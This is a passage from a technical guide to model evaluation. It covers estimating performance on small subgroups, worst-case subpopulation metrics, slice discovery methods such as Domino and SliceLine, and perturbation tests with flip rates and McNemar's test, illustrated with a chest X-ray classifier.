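The first sum runs over the groups and gives less weight to those with a large sampling variance σ²(a). The second penalizes coefficients, keeping them at or near zero unless the data support them. With λ = 0, the estimates equal the raw scores, and with a very large λ, every group's estimate is the same weighted average. λ is set between these extremes by cross-validation. The estimate for elderly Hispanic women is then based largely on results for elderly patients, Hispanic patients and women, unless the group's own results are clear enough to justify a separate coefficient.

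The researchers tested structured regression on a model that predicts whether diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They treated 73,988 admissions as the full population, repeatedly drew test sets of 5,000, and compared the estimates with the true group scores on six metrics. Structured regression was much more accurate than raw scores, especially for groups of at most 25. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value at close to the stated rate. Two simpler pooling methods, empirical Bayes and the James–Stein estimator, had similar accuracy, so the main advantages of structured regression are its intervals and its ability to use extra features.

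*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar et al., 2024) found comparable gains for four small language models, with question topics as the groups. The method combined each topic's raw score with a prediction from other topics. Compared with raw scores, this reduced the mean squared error by 30% on average and narrowed the intervals by about 20%, although some intervals contained the true value less often than the stated 95%. Pooling helped little where most topics had plenty of questions.

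Like the hierarchical models, all these methods can hide an exceptional group. With the same τ² but only ten portable images, seven of them correct, the estimate would be 86%, even though the observed accuracy would be 70%. Readers therefore need the raw counts here too.

The regression can also show whether a weakness is tied to single attributes or to particular combinations of them. Herlihy and colleagues test this by comparing a model that has only separate effects for each attribute with one that also has effects for combinations. They applied this to commercial speech recognition systems, using 4,282 recordings from 105 speakers. When they treated the recordings as independent, particular combinations of race and gender seemed to have an extra effect. When they first averaged the results for each speaker, the evidence for this extra effect disappeared, but race and gender each still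 had a clear effect.

### A working procedure: the meval toolbox

*meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) presents a free Python toolbox that combines many of these steps. It was designed for medical images, but it needs only a table of predictions, true labels and recorded attributes, without access to the model.

The user first chooses metrics that are comparable between groups. Precision, F1 and average precision depend on prevalence, and the expected calibration error tends to be larger in small samples even if the model is equally well calibrated. The toolbox offers sensitivity, specificity, AUROC and a calibration error corrected for sample size. It also includes a rescaled form of precision:

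precision gain = (precision − prevalence) / [(1 − prevalence) × precision]

For the X-ray classifier, precision gain is 0.944 at a prevalence of either 20% or 2%.

Next, the toolbox computes a confidence interval for each group. It uses the Wilson method for accuracy, sensitivity and similar proportions, and DeLong's formula for AUROC. It uses Newcombe's formula instead for AUROC in groups that have at most 50 cases or perfect separation, because DeLong's is unreliable there. The bootstrap is available for every metric.

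For groups defined by several attributes, the user sets a minimum group size and a maximum number of attributes to combine. Testing every pair of groups would require very many tests, so the toolbox tests each group once with the studentized permutation test and applies the Holm correction. To decide which groups to display, it ranks them by p-value and by the size of the gap, then adds the two ranks.

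The comparison group needs to be chosen carefully. Sutariya and Petersen compare women under 25 with people who are neither female nor under 25, which leaves out older women and young men. A significant result could therefore be due to age alone or sex alone. The regression tests of Herlihy and colleagues are better suited to checking whether the combination itself matters.

Two case studies show why the choice of metric matters. In a model that classifies skin lesions as malignant or benign, accuracy differed significantly between groups, but AUROC did not. The researchers attribute the differences in accuracy mainly to prevalence. In a chest X-ray model, specificity for the label "no finding" differed between racial groups, again without a significant difference in AUROC. The groups had similar ROC curves, but the common threshold put them at different points on those curves. Shifted scores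 produce this pattern, which suggests checking the threshold before retraining the model.

### Worst-case subpopulation performance

A list of groups can miss a combination of attributes on which the model performs badly, and continuous attributes such as age have no natural boundaries. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) avoids listing groups by considering the model's worst performance on any subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction α of all cases.

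A loss is a number that is higher for worse outputs. If it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average loss is the error rate. Let Z be the attributes that may define a subpopulation, and let μ(Z) be the expected loss for cases with given values of those attributes. The worst-case performance W(α) is the average of μ(Z) over the fraction α of cases where μ(Z) is highest.

With scanner type as the only attribute, the X-ray classifier has an expected loss of 0.30 on portable images and 0.047 on others:

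| α | Worst subpopulation of that size | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Only portable images | 30.0% |
| 10% | Half portable | 17.4% |
| 24% | About a fifth portable | 10.0% |
| 100% | The whole test set | 6.0% |

The second row corresponds to the ward where half the images are portable and accuracy is 82.6%.

Searching through every possible subpopulation would be impractical, but an equivalent formula, the dual, requires a search over only one number, η:

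W(α) = minimum over η of { η + (1/α) × mean of max[μ(Z) − η, 0] }

The formula holds because the average loss of any subpopulation with a share of at least α is η plus its average of μ(Z) − η, and replacing negative values of μ(Z) − η with zero cannot lower that average. Cases of any kind are at most 1/α times as common in the subpopulation as in the whole, so the right-hand side is an upper limit for every η. The limit is exact when η separates the worst fraction α from the rest. For α = 10%, η is 0.047, and the formula gives 0.047 + 10 × 0.05 × (0.30 − 0.047) = 0.174. In finance, this quantity is called conditional value-at-risk.

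Testers observe whether the model was right on each case, but not the expected loss μ(Z). They cannot simply take the worst 5% of individual results, because the classifier is wrong on 6% of images and the answer would always be an error rate of 100%. Li and colleagues estimate W(α) in stages:

1. Divide the test data into folds and set one aside.
2. On the other folds, train a second model to predict the loss from Z, and find the cutoff above which the worst fraction α of predictions lies.
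3. On the fold set aside, apply the dual formula to the predicted losses.
4. Correct the result by adding the average of (actual loss − predicted loss) / α, counting only the cases above the cutoff and zero for all others.
5. Repeat for each fold and average the results.

The correction makes the estimate less sensitive to errors in the second model. Under the researchers' assumptions, it allows ordinary confidence intervals even if that model learns fairly slowly.

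Testers can set α to the share of a group that matters. For data on the blood thinner warfarin, the researchers suggest 5%, the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over. Alternatively, testers can fix the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest α at which W(α) stays within it. For the X-ray classifier, an acceptable error rate of 10% gives an α of 24%. A smaller α means a more robust model, because the limit then holds for smaller subpopulations.

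Li and colleagues compared four models that predict the right warfarin dose, using data from 4,788 patients. A plain linear model did about as well as the more complex ones, even on the 5% of patients for whom the models performed worst. But for all four models, the loss on those patients was up to six times the average.

They also compared four models that classify land use in satellite images. On images from 2003 to 2013, a model based on CLIP, an image and text model, had the best worst-case performance, though another model had the lowest average loss. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP model classified 56% correctly and the others 51% to 53%. For African images, it classified 38% correctly and the others 31% to 33%. The model with the best worst-case performance on the earlier images was therefore also the most accurate on the later ones, but a comparison of four models on one data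 set is limited evidence that this holds generally.

The true value of W(α) is an upper bound on the average loss of any subpopulation that is defined by Z and has a share of at least α. It is therefore also an upper bound on the average loss after a future change in the mix of cases, provided that no kind of case becomes more than 1/α times as common. The bound may not hold if new kinds of cases appear, or if the model's performance changes on cases with the same attributes. In practice W(α) has to be estimated, and the estimate becomes less precise as α gets smaller.

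The guarantee also depends on the choice of Z. If testers used only the patient's sex, and accuracy were 94% for both men and women, W(α) would be 6% for every α, and the portable images would go unnoticed. Adding attributes can raise the true W(α) but not lower it. When Li and colleagues added the correct label to the attributes of the satellite images, worst-case performance worsened significantly. Using every available attribute is the cautious choice, but it makes μ(Z) harder to estimate and may include subpopulations that no user will encounter. Finding weaknesses linked to unrecorded attributes requires other methods.

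### Harder tasks and noisier labels

A real gap may come from something other than a flaw in the model. The cause affects how to fix the gap, but a doctor who uses the X-ray classifier on portable images still gets three wrong answers in ten.

Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, split a group's expected squared error into three parts:

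expected error = squared bias + variance + irreducible error

Bias is the average deviation from the best possible prediction, and variance measures how much the model changes with the training sample. More training data from the group can reduce either. The irreducible error remains even for a perfect model, because the inputs do not contain enough information. This error can be larger in one group. For example, breast tissue hides part of the lungs on a chest X-ray, and ultrasound images of obese patients are lower in quality.

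Training a model only on the group in question can help explain a performance gap. Petersen and colleagues cite a study by Larrazabal and colleagues in which chest X-ray models trained only on women still did worse on women than on men for some diseases, such as pneumothorax (air around the lung), so a shortage of women in the training data cannot explain that result. Comparing models with human readers also helps. *Deep learning computer-aided detection system for pneumonia in febrile neutropenia patients* reports lower specificity on portable X-rays and suggests poor image quality and awkward positioning as reasons. It adds that human readers in earlier studies also had difficulty identifying these lung abnormalities.

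Another possibility is that the group contains more of the difficult cases. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible model generally performs differently across groups if their data differ. They propose reweighting the whole test set to match the group's mix of cases, then comparing the result with the group's actual score. Suppose the X-ray results break down by severity of illness as follows:

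| Patients | Portable images | Other images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 36 of 60 (60.0%) | 133 of 190 (70.0%) | 169 of 250 (67.6%) |
| Others | 34 of 40 (85.0%) | 1,677 of 1,710 (98.1%) | 1,711 of 1,750 (97.8%) |

Sixty percent of the portable images show severely ill patients. If all images had that mix, accuracy would be 0.6 × 67.6% + 0.4 × 97.8% = 79.7%. The difference in severity therefore explains about 14 of the 24 points between accuracy on portable images and overall accuracy, leaving about 10 points unexplained.

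Some of the 14 points may be due to a fault in the model. If the model does badly on severely ill patients because its training data included few of them, reweighting still attributes the loss to the mix of cases. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a poor fit from a task that is hard for any model. Choosing the control variables also requires knowing how the groups differ. In tests on US census data, differences in the inputs explained more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups when a model predicted income than when it predicted public health insurance.

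Random label errors in a group can also create a gap, because the model loses points for some correct answers. Suppose its true accuracy on portable images were 95.3%, the same as on the others. With two possible labels, and label errors unrelated to the model's errors, about 28% of the portable labels would have to be wrong to lower the score to 70%. Random label errors are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but a 10% error rate would lower the score by nine points. Having experts relabel a sample of the images would show how much of the gap comes from label errors.

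Systematic label errors are harder to detect because they can hide a performance gap between subgroups. Petersen and colleagues describe a commercial program that used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need and so underestimated the needs of groups with less access to care. A test with the same kind of labels would count those underestimates as correct.

Sometimes a performance gap comes from how the testers prepared the data. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) reports a 6% drop in performance on scans from one manufacturer, Fujifilm, compared with the best group. The researchers think this is probably because some original images were tagged as processed copies, which led their selection procedure to pick less suitable images for those patients.

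## Finding failing subsets that nobody labelled

The testers of the X-ray classifier could compare portable images with the rest because each file recorded the scanner type. Without that record, nothing would have identified the 30 errors on portable images as a group among the 120 errors. Slice discovery methods search the test data for such groups, called slices, when nobody has listed the groups to check.

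### Hidden stratification

One label often covers cases that look different. "Lung cancer", for example, includes solid and partly solid tumours, in the centre of the lung or at its edge. A model can fail on one of these subsets while its overall score stays high. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "hidden stratification" for such subsets when they are unrecognised.

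One of their cases is a model for a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors on pneumothorax noticed that many missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set by whether a drain was visible, and 80% had one. AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain, 0.77 for cases without one and 0.87 overall. The model apparently relied on a sign of treatment, so it did worse on untreated patients, whose condition can be life-threatening.

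A model can also do badly on a subset because its cases are rare, hard to see or often mislabelled. A hip fracture model found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones.

Labelling every subtype in advance takes experts a lot of time, and reviewing errors by eye depends on someone noticing the pattern. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues therefore also tried k-means clustering, which groups images that have similar features inside the network. In the high-error cluster, 17% of the pneumothorax images had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. On a set of bone X-rays, the same method hardly separated the known subtypes.

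### The formal problem

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, define the task as finding a slice S for which

average loss in S > average loss overall + ε

where ε is a gap that the tester chooses, and S is as coherent as possible. A slice is coherent if its members share something that a person can recognise. With the error rate as the average loss and an ε of 0.10, the portable images qualify because 0.30 is more than 0.06 + 0.10. Without the demand for coherence, the classifier's 120 errors would themselves be a slice with an error rate of 100%, and finding it would teach the testers nothing.

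Methods differ mainly in how they ensure that the examples in a subset are alike. Some search only combinations of recorded attributes, and others search for images that are close together in a learned representation.

### Searching combinations of recorded attributes

With 20 attributes of five values each, there are 4,750 combinations of two values and 142,500 of three. A search therefore needs a way to rank slices and skip most of them.

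Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, rank slices by a score that rewards a high error rate and penalises small size:

score = α × (slice error rate / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (n / slice size − 1)

For the portable images, the error rate is five times the overall rate and the test set is 20 times as large as the slice. With α = 0.95, the score is 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 19 = 2.85. The method returns only slices with a positive score, so it returns the portable images only if α is above about 0.83. At α = 0.5, the default in the published algorithm, no slice can score above zero, because it would have to contain more errors than the whole test set.

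The search starts with single attribute values, then combines them into pairs, triples and so on. Each added condition can only remove images, so a combination can't have more images or more total errors than any of the simpler slices it comes from, which puts an upper bound on its score. The algorithm skips a combination and everything more specific if the combination is certain to be smaller than the minimum size (by default 32 images or 1% of the data, whichever is larger), or if its upper bound is no better than the scores of the slices already found. The result is still exact, because the skipped slices could not have been among the best.

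DivExplorer, which Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis presented in *Looking for Trouble* (2021), instead computes the divergence of every combination of attribute values whose subgroup is above a minimum size. Divergence is the subgroup's rate of some outcome minus the rate in the whole data set. Their *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification* (2021) applies the method to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The false positive rate was 9% overall and 68% for men under 25 with more than three earlier offences. The reported t-value of 6.1 implies a standard error of about ten percentage points, so the 68% is probably based on only about two dozen defendants who did not reoffend.

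DivExplorer uses Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide a subset's divergence among its attributes and show which contribute most. An attribute's share is the average change in divergence when it is added, taken over every possible order of adding the attributes. In the X-ray example, the classifier is wrong on 40% of portable images of severely ill patients, 34 points above the overall error rate. The divergence is 24 points for all portable images and 26.4 points for all images of severely ill patients. Portable scanning therefore accounts for ½ × 24 + ½ × (34 − 26.4) = 15.8 points, and severe illness for the other 18.2. These shares describe where errors occur, but do not prove that either attribute causes them.

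Images usually come with few recorded attributes. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of attributes that safety experts consider relevant to the domain of use, such as a pedestrian's age or clothing colour. CLIP labels each image with these attributes, and SliceLine then searches the labels for failing subsets.

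Wrong labels make a weak slice look better than it is. Suppose the scanner type were unknown and an automatic labeller marked 160 X-ray images as portable, 80 of them correctly. The error rate on the marked images would be about 17.4%, because half of them come from other scanners. If the labeller's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, testers can recover the true rate:

true error rate = [e₁ × q₀ − e₀ × (1 − q₁)] / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

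Here e₁ and e₀ are the error rates on marked and unmarked images, and q₁ and q₀ are the shares of marked and unmarked images with the right label. With e₁ = 0.174, e₀ = 0.050, q₁ = 0.5 and q₀ = 0.989, the corrected error rate is 30%. This is an approximation, because Gannamaneni and colleagues found that the two kinds of mistake are sometimes related.

### Clustering in a learned representation

An attribute search can't find a weakness that no listed attribute describes. Clustering methods need no list. They use an embedding, a series of numbers that a neural network computes for each image, such that similar images have similar numbers. The best-known method is Domino, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) present in *Domino*. It has three steps:

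1. CLIP or a similar model computes an embedding for each image. These models can also compute embeddings for text, in the same numerical space.
2. A mixture model divides the images into slices. It assumes that within a slice, the embeddings follow a normal distribution and the true labels and model outputs have fixed probabilities.
3. Domino subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class from that of the slice, and picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference.

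To fit the mixture model, a computer maximises

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(slice j) × P(embedding i | j) × [P(label i | j) × P(output i | j)]^γ

where i runs over images and j over slices. With γ = 0, the slices depend only on what the images look like. A larger γ groups together images with the same kind of error, at the cost of some coherence.

To evaluate such methods, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 settings, each with a known weak slice caused by a rare subtype, a misleading correlation or a group with many wrong labels. They fitted Domino on validation data and scored it on separate test data, where it identified the known slice in 36% of settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For natural images, its top-ranked description was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the type of slice.

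A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong, and Eyuboglu and colleagues warn of a false sense of security. For natural images with a misleading correlation, splitting the data into the cells of the confusion matrix worked better than their mixture model.

Results also depend on the embedding. On natural images, using the tested model's own internal features gave results nearly 15 points worse than using CLIP's. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests a likely reason. Training pushes a network to ignore irrelevant variation, so its embeddings may not capture the differences in how images were acquired that make it fail.

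### Results of newer methods

In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) compared a simplified Domino with ordinary subgroup analysis. They trained one classifier to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays and another to detect malignant skin lesions. They fitted Domino on validation data without using the true labels, then assigned the test images (22,281 X-rays and 68,496 skin images) to 15 slices.

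As a check, they added two artificial marks to X-rays, each correlated with disease in the training data. Subgroup analysis used only one of the marks and missed a much larger gap due to the other. Domino had access to neither but found slices that reflected the hidden gap. On the unaltered X-rays, it consistently found slices with less than 60% accuracy, while accuracy on most slices was around 90%. Grouping by the 20 recorded attributes revealed no slice that weak. On the skin images, one slice of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions had an accuracy of only 5%.

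The artificial marks are good evidence that Domino can find hidden groups, but the comparison on real data is biased in its favour, both by the selection effect of picking the worst of many groups and because Domino used the classifier's outputs to form its slices. At least 684 of the roughly 700 errors in the skin slice must be benign lesions that the classifier called malignant. Malignant lesions are so rare in these data that almost any group of images with the output "malignant" would have low accuracy. Splitting the recorded subgroups by the classifier's output as well would have made the comparison fairer.

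Yu and colleagues make coherence part of the search itself. Their method, MCSD, links each image to its nearest neighbours in the embedding space. It gives each image a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and maximises

Σᵢ wᵢ × lossᵢ + λ × Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ

where qᵢⱼ is 1 if image j is one of image i's nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise. The weights may add up to at most a chosen share of the number of images, and the images with the highest weights form the slice. The first sum favours errors, the second favours images that are linked to each other, and λ sets the balance.

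On 886 settings with known weak slices, the researchers measured precision at 10, the share of the ten images most strongly assigned to a slice that truly belong to the known one:

| Method | Misleading correlation | Rare subtype | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |

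MCSD also had the most compact slices, but this is less informative because MCSD maximises compactness. It needs only a loss for each image, so it also works for tasks other than classification. In driving scenes, it found a slice of night-time images on which average precision for pedestrians was 53.8%, compared with 71.4% overall.

None of these methods shows what inside the model led to the errors. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) addresses this with concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then predict the label from those concept predictions alone. The method changes each concept prediction, measures how much the label prediction moves, and keeps the most influential concepts. It then clusters the misclassified images by their predictions for those concepts and describes each cluster by the concepts that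 most determine its membership.

On four data sets with known weak slices, CB-SLICE's precision at 10 was between 0.83 and 1.00 when the parts of the concept model were trained together, while Domino's was between 0.41 and 0.86 on the same models. But in all four data sets, the attributes that define the weak slices, such as the background behind a bird, were among the concepts the models had learned from labelled examples. The results therefore measure how well CB-SLICE finds failures that its concepts can describe, and Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that it may do worse when the concepts are incomplete.

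### Why a discovered slice looks worse than it is

The selection effect for the worst subgroup is much stronger in a search because a search may compare thousands of slices. Suppose a model has a true error rate of 6% everywhere, and a search compares 1,000 independent groups of images. The worst group will have an error rate of about 15% on average if each group has 100 images, and about 23% if each has 32. Sagadeeva and Boehm argue that manual inspection and typically large minimum slice sizes make false discoveries unlikely, but their default minimum of 32 images is too small to ensure this.

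Clustering adds a second distortion, because methods that use the model's errors can collect the failures within a group and leave out its successes. For example, a method might return 40 X-ray images, all taken with portable machines, of which the classifier got 24 wrong. The classifier's error rate is 60% on these 40 images but 30% on all 100 images from portable machines.

Statistical corrections help with the first problem. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) presents Slice Finder, a tool that corrects for multiple tests with α-investing, in which each test uses up part of a limited error allowance and each discovery restores some of it. Slice Finder also requires a minimum effect size, so that a tiny but statistically significant difference does not count.

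A more general remedy is to confirm the slice on data that played no part in the search:

1. Divide the test set at random into two halves, and search only one of them.
2. Describe each promising slice in words that someone could apply to an image without knowing the model's output.
3. Find all the images in the other half that fit the description, including those the model got right.
4. Compare the model's error rate on them with its rate on the remaining images, correcting only for the number of slices carried over.

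The second half of the X-ray test set would contain about 50 portable images. If the model got 15 of them wrong, the error rate would be 30%, with a 95% interval of roughly 17% to 43%, still far above the 4.7% on other images. Testing a rarer slice would require collecting new images.

The description in step 2 is essential because a slice may be defined partly by the model's outputs, as in the skin lesion study. New images then enter the slice because of those outputs, so the model can perform just as badly on the slice in fresh data even if the images share no other feature.

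For step 3, *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to label data by any criterion the tester writes down. Testers should check a sample of these labels by hand, since labelling errors make the comparison less reliable.

### Whether people explain slices correctly

In most methods, a person has to look at the slice and work out what its members have in common. *Divisi* (2025) reports a think-aloud study of 13 practitioners, which found that an interactive search tool can help people uncover surprising patterns. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested people's explanations of what a slice's members share on further images to see whether they were right.

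They showed 15 computer science students slices from a model that detects objects in everyday photographs. The slices came from Domino, PlaneSpot, or random samples of the model's errors. For each slice, a student saw 20 images and described a group on which the model did badly, such as broccoli on pizza. The researchers then looked for images that matched each of the 180 descriptions, and found enough to test 136. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on matching images was more than 20 points below its accuracy on that type of object.

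| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Domino's lead may also be partly due to the test, because the researchers used CLIP to find matching images and Domino can use CLIP to form its slices.

Descriptions that fitted most of the images in a slice were no more likely to be correct than descriptions overall. Of those that matched at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot slices, so a convincing description still needs testing. Three students saw each slice, and for 75% of the slices at least one gave a different explanation from the others. The study covered one model and five types of object, so the percentages may not apply to radiologists looking at X-rays.

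### Acting on a confirmed slice

Gannamaneni and colleagues stress that a slice needs a name before anyone can collect more examples of it, but the name can be misleading. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, trained chest X-ray classifiers with deliberately wrong labels on some frontal images, then compared the words in the reports and metadata of misclassified and correctly classified cases. The word "portable" stood out, which was a useful clue because portable X-rays are usually frontal. But a team that took it literally would have collected more portable images, even though the fault was in the labels.

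New cases should include images that fit the description whether or not the model gets them right. Some should go into the test set to make the estimate more precise, and others into the training set if the developers want to improve the model. After retraining, the developers need to test the other groups again, because a change that improves performance on one group can worsen it on another.

More data from a slice may not reveal why the model fails on it, but testers can test a suspected cause by changing only that factor. Concept bottleneck models make this easy, because testers can overwrite a single concept prediction. In one slice that CB-SLICE found, the model labelled land birds in front of lakes as waterbirds. These errors depended on both the background and a wrong prediction of "medium size", a feature that belonged to waterbirds about 94% of the time. The background alone was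 not enough to explain them, since the model was right on about 80% of land birds pictured on water.

With an ordinary classifier, testers have to change the image instead. For example, they could digitally erase the chest drain from one copy of a pneumothorax X-ray and, as a control, erase a similar area elsewhere in a second copy. If the model's score falls much further for the first copy, the model was relying on the drain.

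## Performance under deliberate changes to the input

Erasing a chest drain from an X-ray tests one suspected cause of an error. Testers can also apply a perturbation, such as blur, to the whole test set, run the model again, and compare the new results with the old ones. Because each changed input is paired with its original, they can see which results changed as well as how far the score fell.

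### Choosing perturbations that occur in use

ISO/IEC describe two ways to find suitable perturbations. Early in a project, testers can break down the domain of use into conditions, such as weather, lighting and road conditions for a self-driving car. Later, they can use failures in real data to identify kinds of change that nobody had listed. The changes should be realistic, such as power line interference in heart recordings or background noise in speech. For the X-ray classifier, blur is an obvious choice because patients move.

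Testers also need to decide in advance how the model should respond to a change and the largest drop in performance they will accept (the margin). A blurred X-ray should get the same label as the sharp one, but testers might allow a lesion measurement to differ by a millimetre. Searching for the most damaging change measures worst-case performance rather than performance in typical use. For an agent, testers can also perturb its tools, for example by making a search fail.

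### Checking that the right answer is unchanged

If a perturbation changes the right answer, or removes the information needed to find it, the test may count a reasonable response as a failure. For comparisons of individual inputs, ISO/IEC recommend minimal pairs, which differ only in the property being tested. In the X-ray example, a radiologist could read a sample of the blurred images, without seeing the originals, to check whether the disease is still visible. If it is not, a wrong answer is weak evidence about the model.

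Changes to text are harder to check. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to paraphrase test questions and then to judge whether each paraphrase asked for the same information as the original. A second model checked that the original and the paraphrase implied each other. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs agreed that both questions asked exactly the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the data set.

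Even a few faulty paraphrases can distort the results if testers use several per question. If each paraphrase has an independent 5% chance of changing the question's meaning, about 23% of sets of five will contain at least one that does. A model that answers every version correctly will then look inconsistent.

Knowledge of the subject can help testers choose changes that don't alter the correct label. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (Ming, Menke and colleagues, 2026) tested models that label medical articles by type, such as randomized trials. An article's type does not depend on the disease or drug studied, so Ming and colleagues used a medical vocabulary to replace only disease and drug terms. For example, they replaced "colorectal cancer" with the synonym "large intestine cancer", or with a bladder cancer, which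 changes the disease but not the study design.

### Drop, flip rate and failure rate

Suppose the testers blur all 2,000 X-ray images, and the classifier gets 100 images wrong that it had got right, and 40 right that it had got wrong:

| | Right when blurred | Wrong when blurred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the original | 1,780 | 100 | 1,880 |
| Wrong on the original | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Total | 1,820 | 180 | 2,000 |

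Accuracy falls from 94% to 91%. Testers can describe the change in several ways:

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | Original accuracy − accuracy when blurred | 3 points |
| Relative drop | Absolute drop / original accuracy | 3.2% |
| Flip rate | Changed outputs / all inputs | 140 / 2,000 = 7% |
| Failure rate | Failed test cases / all test cases | 7%, if a case fails whenever the output changes |

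The relative drop makes models with different starting scores easier to compare, but it can make a serious change look small. Here errors rose by half, from 120 to 180.

The flip rate is more than twice the drop because the 40 gains cancel 40 of the losses. The same drop could have come from 60 losses and no gains, with a flip rate of 3%. The gains are not evidence that blur helps the classifier, because its scores for those images may have been so close to the decision threshold that almost any change to the image could change the output. With only two labels, every changed output switches between right and wrong, but with more labels an output can also change from one wrong answer to another, which raises the flip rate without affecting accuracy.

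Failure rates come from CheckList, a method for testing language software that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) presented in *Beyond Accuracy*. In one of their user studies, practitioners who had CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those without it. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes its three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers to check one ability.
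- An invariance test makes a change that should leave the output the same.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the output in a known direction.

ISO/IEC give two example tests for software that judges whether a text is positive or negative. The first is an invariance test, in which adding a random web address should not change the output. In the second, adding a positive phrase should not noticeably lower the model's confidence that the text is positive. Neither test needs labelled data, because testers only compare outputs. But a model that gives every text the same label passes all invariance tests, so a low failure rate means little without a measure of accuracy.

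### The paired interval and McNemar's test

To calculate the uncertainty of the drop, testers subtract each image's result when blurred from its original result. The difference is 1 for the 100 losses, −1 for the 40 gains and 0 for the rest. Its mean is the drop, and its standard error is

SE = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n = √(140 − 1.8) / 2,000 = 0.0059

where b is the number of losses, c the number of gains and n the number of images. The 95% interval is 3.0 ± 1.15 points, or about 1.85 to 4.15.

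If the testers had ignored the pairing and treated the two columns as separate samples, the standard error would have been

√(0.94 × 0.06 / 2,000 + 0.91 × 0.09 / 2,000) = 0.0083

and the interval 1.4 to 4.6 points. The paired interval is narrower because images that are easy or hard in both versions no longer add to the uncertainty. Without pairing, the testers would need about twice as many images for the same precision.

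McNemar's test checks whether the drop could be due to chance. If blur had no systematic effect, each of the 140 changed results would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = 60² / 140 = 25.7

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and a value as high as 25.7 would occur by chance less than once in a million tests.

When few results change, testers should use exact binomial probabilities instead. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which tests how well language models apply legal rules, provides an example, though it compares two systems rather than two versions of the input. The researchers' own engine answered 150 of 154 questions correctly, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 143. On all seven questions that only one system answered correctly, that system was the engine. If either system had been equally likely to be the correct one each time,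 the chance of the same system being correct all seven times would be 2 × (1/2)⁷ = 0.016.

McNemar's test only compares how many results went from right to wrong with how many went from wrong to right. If 100 of 2,000 results changed in each direction, the statistic would be zero, so testers also need to report the flip rate, the share of results that changed, which here is 10%. For language models that choose words partly at random, they also need the flip rate between two runs of the unchanged prompt, since some answers would have changed anyway.

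### Mean corruption error

Much of the early work on perturbations used ImageNet-C, a benchmark from 2019 that applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and JPEG compression, to photographs at five levels of severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, summarised the results in one number. For each corruption, testers add up the model's error rates at the five levels and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network that serves as a baseline:

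corruption error = Σ model's error rate at level s / Σ AlexNet's error rate at level s

The mean corruption error (mCE) averages a model's errors over 15 corruptions, after dividing them by AlexNet's errors so that the hardest corruptions don't dominate the average. The models must not have been trained on the test corruptions.

A model can have a low mCE simply because it makes few errors on clean images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, therefore also defines a relative corruption error, which subtracts the clean error rate from each term. In this invented example, the two measures rank two networks differently:

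| Network | Clean error | Average error under noise | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| First | 20% | 50% | 62.5% | 75% |
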